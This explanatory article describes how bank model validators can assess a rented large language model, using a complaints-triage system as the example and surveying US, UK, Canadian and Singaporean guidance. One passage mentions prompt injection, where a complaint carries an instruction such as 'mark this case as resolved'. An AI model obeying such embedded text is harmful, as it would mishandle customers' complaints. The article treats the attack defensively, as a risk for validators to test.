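# How independent model validation teams can challenge LLM systems they cannot retrain

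## What does a model validation team do, and what changes when the model is rented?

Model validation is the independent checking of the models that a bank or other financial firm uses to make decisions. Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, what a security is worth and how much capital to hold against losses. Larger banks have a separate team that tests each important model before its first use and keeps testing it afterwards. The validators did not build the model and have no stake in its approval. They can object to it, and when validation works, their objections lead to changes.

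Model validation developed around statistical models, many of which the bank's own staff could open and repair. Since 2023, financial firms have also been building on large language models, programs that read and write text. *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions* (Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which draws on work at the American bank Wells Fargo, notes that these models usually come from vendors or as open-source releases, with few details of how the developers made them. When a bank rents such a model, its validators still have to judge whether the system built on it is fit for use, but if it is not, nobody at the bank can repair the model itself.

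### Model risk and effective challenge

Validators exist to control *model risk*. Much of the vocabulary comes from *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by two American bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It defined model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. A bank may fit a credit score to bad data and misjudge the people it scores, or it may take a score that works for existing cardholders and apply it to first-time mortgage applicants, whom the data never covered. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 successor, which has the same title, narrowed the harm to "adverse financial consequences". The older wording fits customer service better, since a customer can be harmed long before the bank loses any money.

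Banks divide the work of managing risk among "three lines of defence". *Corporate governance* (2026), from the Basel Committee, the international body of bank supervisors, assigns the first line to the business units, which own the risks they take. The second line consists of the risk and compliance functions, which are independent of those units, and the third is internal audit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues put model developers in the first line and validators in the second. Auditors check that the validators did their job independently, but do not validate the model again. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026) adds that the second line should form its own view of the business unit's risks and controls and keep evidence that it challenged the unit, which matters in any later dispute.

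Supervisors call good work by validators *effective challenge*, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The OCC issued guidance on validation in 2000. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC issued broader guidance covering a model's whole life, with effective challenge as the guiding principle. The agencies say effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Validators have better incentives when they are more independent of the developers and their pay rewards critical work. Competence includes technical skill and knowledge of the business that uses the model. Influence comes from explicit authority, stature in the firm and the backing of senior managers.

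On influence, the agencies said that risk staff should have the authority to restrict a model's use. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should forbid the model, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. It should reject a model whose flaws are too deep to fix. As evidence of influence, the agencies suggested actual cases in which the bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation.

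A third agency, the FDIC, adopted this text in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). All three agencies replaced it on April 17, 2026 with the guidance announced in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps effective challenge and bases it on expertise, independence and organizational standing. The wording is fairly close to the old, but the new text contains nothing on validators' pay and no instruction to reject a badly deficient model. The agencies also wrote that the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review rather than on organizational structure, and that they will not criticize a bank for departing from the guidance. Generative AI is outside the guidance's scope.

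### Validation of an ordinary credit score

Both the old and the new guidance divide validation into conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. A credit scorecard shows what each involves. The scorecard that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe is a logistic regression, which turns facts about an applicant into a probability of default (usually three missed payments within twelve months). The bank sorts each fact, such as income, into a few groups and gives every group a number called its weight of evidence:

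$$\text{weight} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{group's share of all non-defaulters}}{\text{group's share of all defaulters}}\right)$$

Suppose the bank has records of 10,000 past customers, of whom 500 defaulted. One income group contains 850 of the 9,500 who paid (8.95%) and 150 of the 500 who defaulted (30%). Its weight is ln(0.0895/0.30), about −1.2, and a negative weight means the group is risky. The regression then combines the weights into a prediction.

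To assess *conceptual soundness*, validators judge the design. They ask why each fact is in the scorecard, whether the bank may legally use it, and whether the past customers resemble today's applicants. They can recompute the −1.2 by hand and refit the regression from the original records.

*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5% should see about five defaults after twelve months. Seven would be weak evidence that the predictions were wrong. Even with a perfectly accurate scorecard, the bank would see ten or more defaults about 3% of the time, if customers default independently. So validators compare the count with a range of plausible counts and prefer larger groups.

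*Ongoing monitoring* gives banks some evidence during the twelve-month wait. They compare the share of applicants in each group today with the share when they built the scorecard. A big shift is a reason to doubt the predictions before any defaults have come in, but it is only a warning. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a new lender that looks up everyone's credit file for marketing. Each lookup adds an enquiry to the customer's file, and a scorecard that treats recent enquiries as a bad sign gives these customers lower scores, although none of them has become riskier. Monitoring also covers overrides, the cases in which staff set the model's output aside. The Federal Reserve and OCC held that a high rate of overrides is often a sign that the model needs revision.

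When the results are bad, the mildest repair is recalibration. Xu (2026), in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, works with models of mortgage prepayment, but the arithmetic carries over to default. Write θ for the log-odds of the model's prediction *p*, that is, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)). The corrected log-odds are

$$\alpha + \beta\theta$$

If customers default more often than predicted while the model still ranks them well, the bank raises α. Adding 0.3 turns a prediction of 5% into 6.6% and a prediction of 20% into 25%, without changing the customers' ranking. A fall in β is more serious because it means the score is less strongly related to the outcome. In Xu's scheme, strong enough evidence of such a fall triggers a review of that relationship. The bank may then retrain the same design on newer data, as Xu does every January with the preceding ten years of loans, or redevelop the model with other inputs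 or another method. Both repairs require the bank to have the data and be able to set the model's parameters.

### A complaints system on a rented model

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 customer complaints a month. Some, such as those reporting fraud or alleging discrimination, must go straight to a specialist team. The bank has built a system that reads every complaint and flags the ones that staff must escalate. A needless flag wastes a little of a specialist's time, but a missed escalation is worse because it leaves a serious complaint in the ordinary queue. This use is similar to one that Bhattacharyya and colleagues list, in which a model summarizes complaint calls to find out what upset the customers.

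The system runs on a language model, which assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, which the developer sets by training the model on an enormous amount of text. To produce an answer, the software picks one word or fragment according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. This is called *sampling*, and it is why the same complaint can get different answers on different runs. If the model gives "escalate" a probability of 80% and "do not escalate" 20%, plain sampling will leave the complaint unflagged about one time in five. Some vendors let customers reduce the randomness, but Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that it can still prevent a validator from reproducing an output exactly.

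The model runs on the vendor's computers. The bank's software uses it by making an *API call* (API stands for application programming interface), which sends text to the vendor over the internet and receives text back. The text it sends is the *prompt*, which contains the bank's instructions and the complaint. Before sending it, the software may search the bank's complaints policy for passages that seem to apply and add them to the prompt, which is called *retrieval*. The validators have to judge the whole *system* that the bank uses, which includes the vendor's model, the prompt, the retrieved documents, any tools and filters, and the people who review the flags.

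A missed escalation is harder to detect than a bad loan approved by the scorecard, regardless of who owns the model. A bad loan eventually becomes apparent because the customer stops paying, but a missed escalation may never be discovered, since nobody has a reason to reread a complaint that the system passed over.

### What the validator can see and change

How much a validator has to work with depends on where the model came from. The developer of an *open-weight* model has published its weights, so anyone can download and run it. This gives a validator more to work with than a rented model does, but less than a model the bank built.

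| | Built in-house | Open-weight, run in-house | Vendor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Full access | Usually a general description | Usually a general description |
| Weights or coefficients | Can read and change | Can read and change | Can do neither |
| Probabilities behind an answer | All | All | Only what the vendor returns |
| Timing of changes | Bank decides | Bank decides | Vendor decides, though a dated version name may hold the model still for a while |
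| Further training | Yes | Yes, with enough data and hardware | Only if the vendor sells it |
| Prompt, retrieved documents, filters, human review | Can read and change | Can read and change | Can read and change |
| Log of inputs and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the bank's own calls |

Open weights give limited help in assessing conceptual soundness. The validator can read all of the billions of weights, but no single weight has a meaning like the −1.2 for the income group, and the training data is usually missing. Open weights do let the bank control when the model changes, so the model it validated in March is the one it runs in October unless its own staff change it.

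With a vendor model, the bank can still recalibrate, but only in a limited way. If the system returns a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, the bank can apply a correction like Xu's to the score or lower the threshold for a flag. Neither step changes how the model ranks the complaints. If the model scores a veiled allegation of discrimination below 3,000 complaints about waiting times, the bank can catch the allegation only by flagging those 3,000 as well.

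A bank that rents its model mostly loses the ability to retrain it. The nearest substitute is *fine-tuning*, in which the customer supplies examples (here, past complaints with the correct decision) and the vendor trains a copy of the model further on them. This option is becoming less available. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI notified developers of changes to its self-serve fine-tuning. A customer's post on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes an email describing a wind-down in which existing active customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying base model. Other vendors may continue to offer fine-tuning, but a bank would be unwise to include it in a remediation plan without a contract that secures it.

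The vendor may also control the tools around the model. According to its *Deprecations* page, OpenAI scheduled both its Evals platform, where customers tested their models, and its service for storing reusable prompts to shut down on November 30, 2026. Validators who kept test cases on Evals had about six months' notice to move them. Prompts and test cases are among the few parts of such a system that a bank can fully own, so it makes little sense to leave the only copy with the vendor.

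Only the vendor redevelops the model, and it does so for all customers at once, on its own timetable. The Federal Reserve and OCC anticipated some of this in 2011, when "vendor model" meant something more like a bought-in credit score. They told banks to demand evidence of how the vendor had developed and tested the product, to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking where they could not see the code, and to plan for the product becoming unavailable. They also expected vendors to update their products over time. Updates to a credit score are useful to the bank when they come with proper release notes, but an update to a language model can change the behavior of a system that the validators have already approved, and the bank may not be told.

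The bank can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite the prompt, change the retrieved documents, send more complaints to human readers, narrow the system's use, move to another model or switch the system off. The people who trained the vendor model are outside the bank's three lines, and no validator at the bank can order them to change it. To demonstrate influence through the kind of track record the agencies had in mind in 2011, the validators would have to point to changes in the rest of the system and to occasions when the bank used the model less, or not at all, because they objected.

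## Do supervisors require validation of generative AI?

American federal bank supervisors do not explicitly require banks to validate generative AI, meaning AI that produces new text, images or code. They left it out of their April 2026 model risk guidance, and the framework the OCC published in November is for its own bank examiners. The agencies can still act if a bank's use of AI is unsafe or breaks the law. British expectations are broader, as Canada's will be from May 2027, and Singapore issued guidelines specifically on AI in October 2026. An American validator who wants to test something like the complaints system will mostly have to rely on the bank's own policies.

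### What the April guidance leaves out

The April guidance, called SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC, replaced the 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. In it, the three agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A credit scorecard fits this definition. A language model is harder to classify because it works with probabilities but gives the bank text. The agencies avoided the question with a footnote that excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that takes actions, such as making a payment) from the guidance because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

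The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, which leads to some odd results. Suppose the bank had sorted its complaints with an older kind of program, a classifier that its own staff trained on past complaints. The guidance would cover that classifier. If the bank replaced it with a rented language model that does the same job, the guidance would no longer apply, even though validators can inspect the new model far less and a missed fraud report hurts the customer just as much.

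The distinction is also hard to maintain in practice. A bank might use a language model to read payslips and pass the applicant's income to an ordinary scorecard. The scorecard is in scope, and the agencies list input quality among the factors that determine a model's risk. So a validator reviewing the scorecard has good reason to test how often the language model misreads payslips, even though the guidance doesn't cover the language model itself.

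The same footnote leaves banks responsible for choosing controls for any tool that the guidance does not cover, and their own risk management and governance should guide that choice. Stanley (2026) similarly argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to face the technology's risks, even though it may be moving too fast for definitive guidance. However, the footnote does not mention validation, and a bank could read it as permission to choose other controls, such as staff training or limits on access.

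The guidance is not enforceable, even for the models it covers. The agencies promise not to criticize departures from it, but an exception, again in a footnote, lets supervisors act on violations of law or on "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk". American supervisors can act against a bank for unsafe or unsound practices whether or not the system involved counts as a model. Examiners therefore cannot use the guidance to fault a bank merely for never validating its complaints system. They would have a much stronger case if the system had buried fraud reports for a year and nobody at the bank had checked.

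The *American Banker* opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* notes that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule under the Congressional Review Act. It infers that the old guidance carried full supervisory expectation despite its label, and predicts that examiners will keep asking banks how they test and challenge generative AI. The prediction is reasonable, but the GAO finding is weak support for it. The act lets Congress review and overturn what agencies issue, and for that purpose "rule" is a broad term that can include non-binding statements of policy.

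The agencies also expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may be relevant to smaller banks with many or complex models. A small bank that uses a vendor's language model is therefore outside the guidance because of both its size and the type of model.

### The section on vendor models

The guidance has a short section on products from vendors. In it the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that a bank may not get the code, data or methodology it would have for a model of its own, and hold that the principles of model risk management apply all the same. Either the bank or an outside party can do the validation. Sound practice, in their account, includes:

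- understanding the vendor model's conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance;
- monitoring it and analyzing outcomes, to see whether it is accurate, reliable and still fit for its purpose;
- using that analysis to support any overlay, meaning an adjustment that the bank makes to the model's output;
- documenting, justifying and evaluating whatever the bank did to customize the model.

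The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell counts "streamlined expectations" for vendor models among the main changes from the 2011 guidance. The new section is shorter and omits the old instructions to obtain the vendor's evidence of its testing and to plan for the product becoming unavailable. Losing these instructions hurts banks that rent language models, since vendors often retire models and a bank's request for evidence carries more weight when supervisory guidance supports it.

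Because of the footnote, none of this formally applies to a rented language model. A bank can still adopt the section as its own policy for generative AI, and most of it can be applied without difficulty. Validators can monitor the complaints system and analyze its outcomes without the vendor's help. They can also document the customization, including the prompt, the retrieved policy passages and the filters. They usually can't gain an adequate understanding of the development data, because the vendor offers only a general description. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies allow some flexibility, writing that for some models it may be more practical to use interpretability measures, or to benchmark against other models, than to evaluate the theory behind the design.

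The agencies also wrote that validation generally comes before a model's first use, but that an urgent business need may justify using it sooner. In that case, they say, the bank should tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. This rule seems sensible for generative AI too, provided that the bank sets a date for the validation, since otherwise the business unit could keep using an unvalidated model indefinitely.

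### How hard can American examiners push?

Examiners began asking banks about AI without waiting for new guidance. They were doing so during routine examinations by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need to ensure that banks' AI systems operate safely.

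But in August two of the three agencies, the OCC and FDIC, finalized standards that direct examiners to material financial risks and limit how far they look back, as Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* contrasts financial risk with concerns about process and documentation. On its own, a missing validation report looks a lot like a concern about process and documentation.

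This affects how validators should write up their objections. A bank that has followed recent regulatory news is unlikely to worry about an objection such as "The business unit did not complete the validation template." "The system misses one in eight complaints that allege discrimination, and the bank has legal duties towards those customers" would be much harder to ignore, because a breach of law remains a ground for action however the agencies treat generative AI. For customer-facing systems, citing legal duties will probably work better than citing financial losses, since the direct loss from a mishandled complaint is often small.

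In April the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue "in the near future" a request for information on model risk management, particularly for generative and agentic AI. A request for information is a set of public questions that usually comes well before any new guidance. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026. Meanwhile, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that a group of state attorneys general has asked Congress to take the opposite approach, after a year in which the federal agencies repeatedly excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

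### The OCC's framework for examiners

When the OCC adopted the new guidance in April, it also withdrew the model risk booklet from its handbook for examiners. On November 4, 2026, it gave examiners new material on AI in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026). Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, for the technologies it used to call artificial intelligence, together with their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The bulletin adds that its framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the other technologies.

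The OCC's supervisory framework sets no expectations for banks. Banks need not use it to assess themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Examiners may use it to supplement their existing reviews of model risk, compliance, technology and operations, and they should not treat AI as a separate category of risk. Nearly every recommendation contains the word "may" or "could". Still, banks have good reason to read the framework, because it is the closest thing American validators have to a list of the questions an examiner might ask about a language model.

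Its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, with less autonomy for the system, more direct human oversight and "more independent validation". A bank may classify its uses by their consequences, the system's autonomy and the degree of human oversight, without considering how sophisticated the technology is. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

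The OCC divides the rest into sixteen components, which Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes. In the component on model risk management, the OCC accepts that certain principles "may be instructive" for validating and monitoring generative AI. The scope, frequency and independence of the work may depend on the consequences of the use, the rate of change, the randomness of the outputs and the bank's reliance on "third-party or continuously updated models". All of these apply to the complaints system. The obvious reading is that a model the vendor keeps changing needs more frequent checks than a scorecard, but "adapted" could also mean "reduced", and a business unit might argue that full independent validation is pointless if the model will soon be different. The OCC's main principle is a fair answer to that argument, because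 it ties more independent validation to greater consequences, and a vendor's frequent updates do not reduce the consequences.

Testing is a separate component, with the same flexible approach to its range, rigor, frequency and independence. Third-party risk is another component, as is internal audit and independent challenge. The OCC groups these with documentation under "assurance", meaning evidence that the controls on a system continue to work. This definition is useful to validators assessing a vendor, because the bank's contract and any security certificate are not evidence that the system still flags the right complaints.

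Two other components apply to the complaints system. The OCC distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before the bank acts on it, from a human "on the loop", who watches the system and can step in. The complaints system has a human in the loop only for the complaints it flags, because a specialist reads each of those. The complaints it does not flag, where the serious errors are, have no human in the loop, and a validator should record that. The component on monitoring covers both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The rare events matter here because a system can be right about 99% of all complaints and still miss half of the fraud reports, if only a few complaints in a thousand report fraud.

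### Can the rules on outsourcing fill the gap?

A rented model is also a purchased service, so it falls under American supervisors' separate 2023 guidance on third-party relationships, which covers everything from choosing a supplier to ending the contract. The guidance keeps the bank responsible for activities it outsources, with no exception for generative AI. It suggests that banks consider contract terms that let them audit the supplier and require the supplier to tell them about significant changes to its operations. A validator could cite these passages when asking for notice before a supplier changes or retires a model. If the supplier refuses to negotiate, as a large AI company might, the bank should understand the resulting limitations and decide whether it can accept the remaining risk.

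This guidance may not last long. On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the credit union supervisor proposed replacing it with a text that would "move away from overly broad, process-driven approaches", as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Banks would remain liable for what their suppliers do in regulated activities. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period* (2026) reports that the agencies have extended the comment deadline from November 16 to December 16, so the 2023 guidance still stands for now. Both the 2023 guidance and its proposed replacement are non-binding.

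Outsourcing guidance is an imperfect substitute for model validation because it mainly covers whether the vendor is solvent, secure and contractually obliged to cooperate. A vendor could meet all these requirements even if its model were bad at recognizing veiled allegations of discrimination.

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), has no exemption like the American one. Its supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to calculate capital requirements with their own models. The PRA defines a model more broadly than the American agencies do. Both the inputs and the output can be qualitative, so the definition covers a system that reads complaints and returns "escalate". A supervisory statement sets out expectations rather than rules, but the PRA has not promised to ignore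 departures from this one. It also expects each bank to name a senior manager with overall responsibility for model risk, so validators have a specific person to go to when a business unit ignores them.

In SS1/23, the PRA asks banks that use vendor models to satisfy themselves that the model has been validated to the same standard as their own models, to verify that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and to validate their own use of the product, with monitoring based on their own outcomes. A bank that rents a large language model can validate its own use, but it will struggle with the first two requests because a vendor that does not disclose its training data leaves the bank with very little to verify. Taken literally, SS1/23 might rule out most rented language models for important uses. A more practical reading is that validators should record what they could not verify and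 restrict the model's use accordingly.

In September 2025, Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published a new version of its Guideline E-23 that explicitly includes AI and machine learning methods in the definition of a model. The guideline applies to insurers as well as banks, and to models that an institution buys as well as those it builds. It takes effect on May 1, 2027, so Canadian institutions are still preparing for it as of December 2026.

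The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued guidelines specifically on AI risk management on October 7, 2026, after consulting on a draft in November 2025. In the draft, which covered generative AI and AI agents, MAS asked financial institutions to rate each use by its impact, its complexity and how heavily the institution relies on it. MAS also proposed a twelve-month transition period. The draft addressed a problem that SS1/23 leaves open, which is what to do when a vendor discloses too little about its model. It pointed institutions to *compensatory testing*, meaning extra tests of their own to make up for the missing information. For instance, if the vendor will not explain how it checked for bias, the bank can test whether complaints with the same content get the same flag when the customer's English is less fluent. MAS may have changed these draft terms in the final text.

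Of all these approaches, compensatory testing suits a rented model best. The validator can still test the model when the vendor refuses to answer questions, and the amount of extra testing depends on how much the vendor withholds. Testing cannot fully replace the missing information, because a bank can test only for failures its staff have thought of, and knowledge of the training data might have suggested others. An American bank could adopt this approach now without anyone's permission.

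### Should banks validate general assistants at all?

The complaints system is a fairly easy case because it performs one task. Many banks have also given staff a general assistant, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts emails, summarizes documents and answers questions inside office software. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks as racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose tools. There is disagreement over whether validators should review them, and the American exemption has intensified it.

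The best argument against validation is that validators judge whether a model is fit for a specific use, and a general assistant has thousands of uses, most of which nobody wrote down. A test of 500 prompts would cover a tiny part of what staff do with it, and a certificate based on that test might make them trust it more than they should. Nobody validates a search engine or a word processor. On this view, banks should treat the assistant as office software, control which data it can reach, teach staff its weaknesses and make the person who uses an answer responsible for it. Validators are also scarce, and reviewing a drafting tool takes time they could spend on credit models. The OCC's example of the drafting assistant supports this side, and so does part of the *American Banker* piece, which argues that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment.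 The same piece also raises the concern that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it.

The other side's best argument is that employees will use these tools in ways that affect decisions. A credit officer with a 200-page loan file will eventually ask the assistant for a summary. If the summary leaves out a breached loan condition, the officer may approve a loan that the full file would have stopped. Making the officer responsible doesn't help much, because nobody can spot an omission without reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. If 5,000 employees each ask for ten summaries a week and 1% of the summaries omit something important, the bank produces 500 misleading summaries every week. Because they all come from the same model, the omissions may follow a pattern, and a vendor update could make them all worse at once.

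The first argument is right that no validator can certify Copilot in general, but a validator can test whether it summarizes loan files well enough for credit officers to rely on the summaries. The disagreement then depends on whether the bank knows what its staff have come to use Copilot for. If the bank keeps and reviews usage logs, or blocks Copilot from loan files, it can reasonably exempt casual drafting from validation. If it does neither, the exemption depends on an unchecked assumption about staff behavior.

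The April guidance contains a workable compromise, although the agencies wrote it for ordinary models. A bank may decide that a model is immaterial and do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that could make it material. For an assistant, the bank could list the permitted uses, sample the logs every month and refer any use that regularly informs decisions about customers or money to the validators. Once credit officers paste loan files into the assistant every day, the bank's credit process uses a language model, and the validators should test that process as they would the complaints system.

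## How can validators judge a design they cannot inspect?

When a bank rents a model, the part of validation that becomes hardest is assessing conceptual soundness, or whether the model is well designed. Under the Federal Reserve's April guidance, the design includes the developers' main modeling choices, assumptions, qualitative judgments and selection of data. The guidance also calls for a critical review of the developers' own tests. Validators can investigate all of this for a credit scorecard, but they can investigate little of it for a rented language model.

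| Question about the design | Credit scorecard | Rented language model |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the developers choose this method? | Read their written reasons | Read the vendor's general description |
| Did the development data resemble today's cases? | Compare the records | The vendor knows more than it tells customers |
| What does each input contribute to the result? | Read the weights | Nobody can say in general |
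| What did the developers' tests find? | Rerun them | Read the vendor's summary |

A better contract could fill some of these gaps, since the vendor knows roughly what data it used and could tell a large customer in confidence. But the vendor could not explain in general how the model turns inputs into outputs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues think solving this problem may require a new idea of what an explanation is. They also consider it virtually impossible to test the integrity of training data that runs to petabytes (millions of gigabytes).

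Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, concludes that banks should document their own prompts, fine-tuning data and later adjustments instead of trying to audit the vendor's model. This is sensible because the bank designed those parts, so validators can require it to justify them. Breeden also wants continuous monitoring to replace validation before deployment as the main control, partly on the grounds that language models keep learning from new data. That overstates the problem, because a vendor's model does not normally learn from the bank's complaints as it processes them. A careful review of the design therefore stays useful until the vendor or the bank changes something.

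### Validating the system for one use

The review starts with a written statement of what the system will be used for. For the complaints system, it might be: "The system reads written complaints from retail customers and flags those that bank policy reserves for specialists. It does not reply to customers or close complaints." With this statement, validators know what counts as an error, and the business unit can't later extend the approval to drafting replies. Bhattacharyya and colleagues recommend enforcing the limit in software by locking the system to the approved task.

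*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) draws on work at the consulting and software firm Prometeia and proposes validating the whole application, covering its data, design, performance, governance and IT. Bhattacharyya and colleagues keep closer to the traditional structure and divide conceptual soundness into six reviews, including the choice of model, the prompt and a comparison with alternatives. Validators can apply both proposals by going through the complaints system part by part.

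Validators would begin by asking whether the bank had good reasons to choose this model for this task. "It was the most advanced one available" is a poor reason. Payzun and colleagues point out that a smaller model may be enough for a narrow classification task, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues want developers to justify a generative model against simpler methods. If the bank's old classifier catches nearly as many serious complaints, the bank has taken on an opaque model for little benefit. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also ask for a review of the research literature on the model, which is worth doing, although much of that literature will be about earlier versions.

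The prompt deserves to be read as closely as a contract. Suppose the bank's policy covers complaints that "allege or imply" discrimination, but the prompt tells the model to escalate complaints that "mention" it. A customer writes that the branch manager was friendly until the customer's wife arrived in a headscarf. The policy clearly covers this complaint, but the prompt arguably doesn't, and a validator can find the mismatch without running the model. Validators can also check whether the software shortens long complaints. If it cuts them to save money, an allegation on the last page may never reach the model.

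Retrieval depends as much on the documents as on the search. For example, the bank may have revised its policy in September but left the old version in the index, so the search sometimes returns a superseded rule that lets branch staff handle small frauds themselves. The model may follow that passage perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Payzun and colleagues therefore recommend testing retrieval separately from the answer.

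If the system can look up a customer's earlier complaints, validators should check what happens when the lookup fails. A model that receives an empty result may treat a fifth complaint about the same fraud as the first. Validators should also check that the lookup tool can only read records. A complaint is text from a stranger and may contain instructions to the model, such as "mark this case as resolved". This is called *prompt injection*, and it does much less damage when the system cannot close cases.

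Filters can cause the errors that the bank fears most. A customer who quotes a slur that an employee used is making a serious allegation, but an input filter that blocks abusive language may stop the complaint before the model reads it. Payzun and colleagues say validators should check that such guardrails exist and test whether they work under realistic conditions. For this system, validators should trace every route by which a complaint gets no answer, including a blocked input, a refusal by the vendor's model and a timeout on a busy day. Each of these complaints should go to a human reader rather than being marked "not flagged", as happens in badly written software.

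Human review also has weaknesses. The bank might ask staff to reread a sample of unflagged complaints, nearly all of which will be harmless. Breeden cites research in which airport screeners tended to miss rare targets, and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts became worse at finding defects as defects became rarer. People also come to trust a system that is usually right. Validators can measure the problem by slipping known serious complaints into the sample and counting how many the readers catch.

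### Finding the part that failed

Payzun and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. A black-box test uses only the input and the final output. A grey-box test adds some of what happened in between, such as the retrieved passages, and a white-box test uses the full record of steps, including every tool call and its parameters. The name "white-box" is slightly misleading because these tests don't involve the vendor's weights. A bank can run them on its own system even if the model is closed, provided that its software keeps good logs.

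With these logs, validators can rerun a case and change one part at a time, a method called *ablation*. Suppose the complaints system missed 40 serious complaints in testing. The validators rerun all 40 without changing anything, and the system flags 5, because its answers vary from run to run. They then paste the correct policy passage into each prompt by hand, and the system flags 28. It would probably have flagged about 5 of those without the passage, so retrieval seems to account for about 23 of the misses, and the bank can repair that part itself. If the system still misses some of the others after the bank improves the prompt, the weakness probably lies in the vendor's model, and the bank will have to send such complaints to people or try another model.

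Banks have already validated closed tools in a similar way. *Managing the Model Risks of Generative AI Productivity Tools in Banking*, by Gonis, Kalantzaki and colleagues from Virgin Money and PwC, describes how the team tested a general assistant for bank staff. The team built tests for specific uses, evaluated more than a thousand outputs with a mix of automated scoring and expert review, and designed the method to meet Britain's SS1/23.

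Both proposals leave much untested. Bhattacharyya and colleagues do not address the vendor's training data and rely on extra software to catch biased outputs, so a bias that the software doesn't recognize would get through. They also concentrate on systems that write new text, such as summaries, so much of their advice on invented facts is of little use for a system that only answers yes or no. Payzun and colleagues cover more of the system, but their position paper reports no measured results. Neither team shows that validators who follow its method find more faults than validators who don't, or says how much evidence is enough to approve a given use. The bank has to set that standard itself, and the next section covers the statistics.

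### What the vendor's documents can show

The main evidence a vendor publishes about a new model is usually a *system card*, a report on the vendor's tests of the model's abilities and risks. Validators should read it mainly for the weaknesses the vendor admits. If the vendor reports weaker results in Spanish, for instance, the bank should test more Spanish complaints. Good results deserve less weight, because the vendor chose the tests and ran them without the bank's prompt, documents or filters.

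Published benchmarks have the same limitation. FinanceBench, which Payzun and colleagues discuss, consists of questions about company filings. A high score would be a reason to shortlist a model for an analyst's assistant, but it is almost no evidence that the model can recognize a veiled allegation of discrimination. The training data may also have included the benchmark questions, in which case the score partly reflects memory.

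*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The index scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, each a specific piece of information a company could make public. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, the computing power they used for training, and how people use their models and what effects that use has. They disclosed more about their evaluations, though often too little for an outsider to repeat them.

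Vendors' behavior probably changed less than the fall from 58 to 40 suggests. Wan and colleagues rewrote the index for 2025, made some criteria stricter and kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. They also scored some companies for the first time. But whatever the trend, a bank has to work with the current level of disclosure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36, while IBM scored 95, which suggests that the secrecy is at least partly a choice. Microsoft, whose Copilot many banks use, declined to take part.

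The index covers public information, but a bank may learn more under a confidentiality agreement, and the index's indicators would make a good questionnaire. For example, Wan and colleagues ask whether the developer publishes a change log and a policy for retiring versions, and whether it discloses *quantization*, which means storing the weights less precisely so that the model is cheaper to run. Quantization can alter a model's answers, so a bank should want to know about it.

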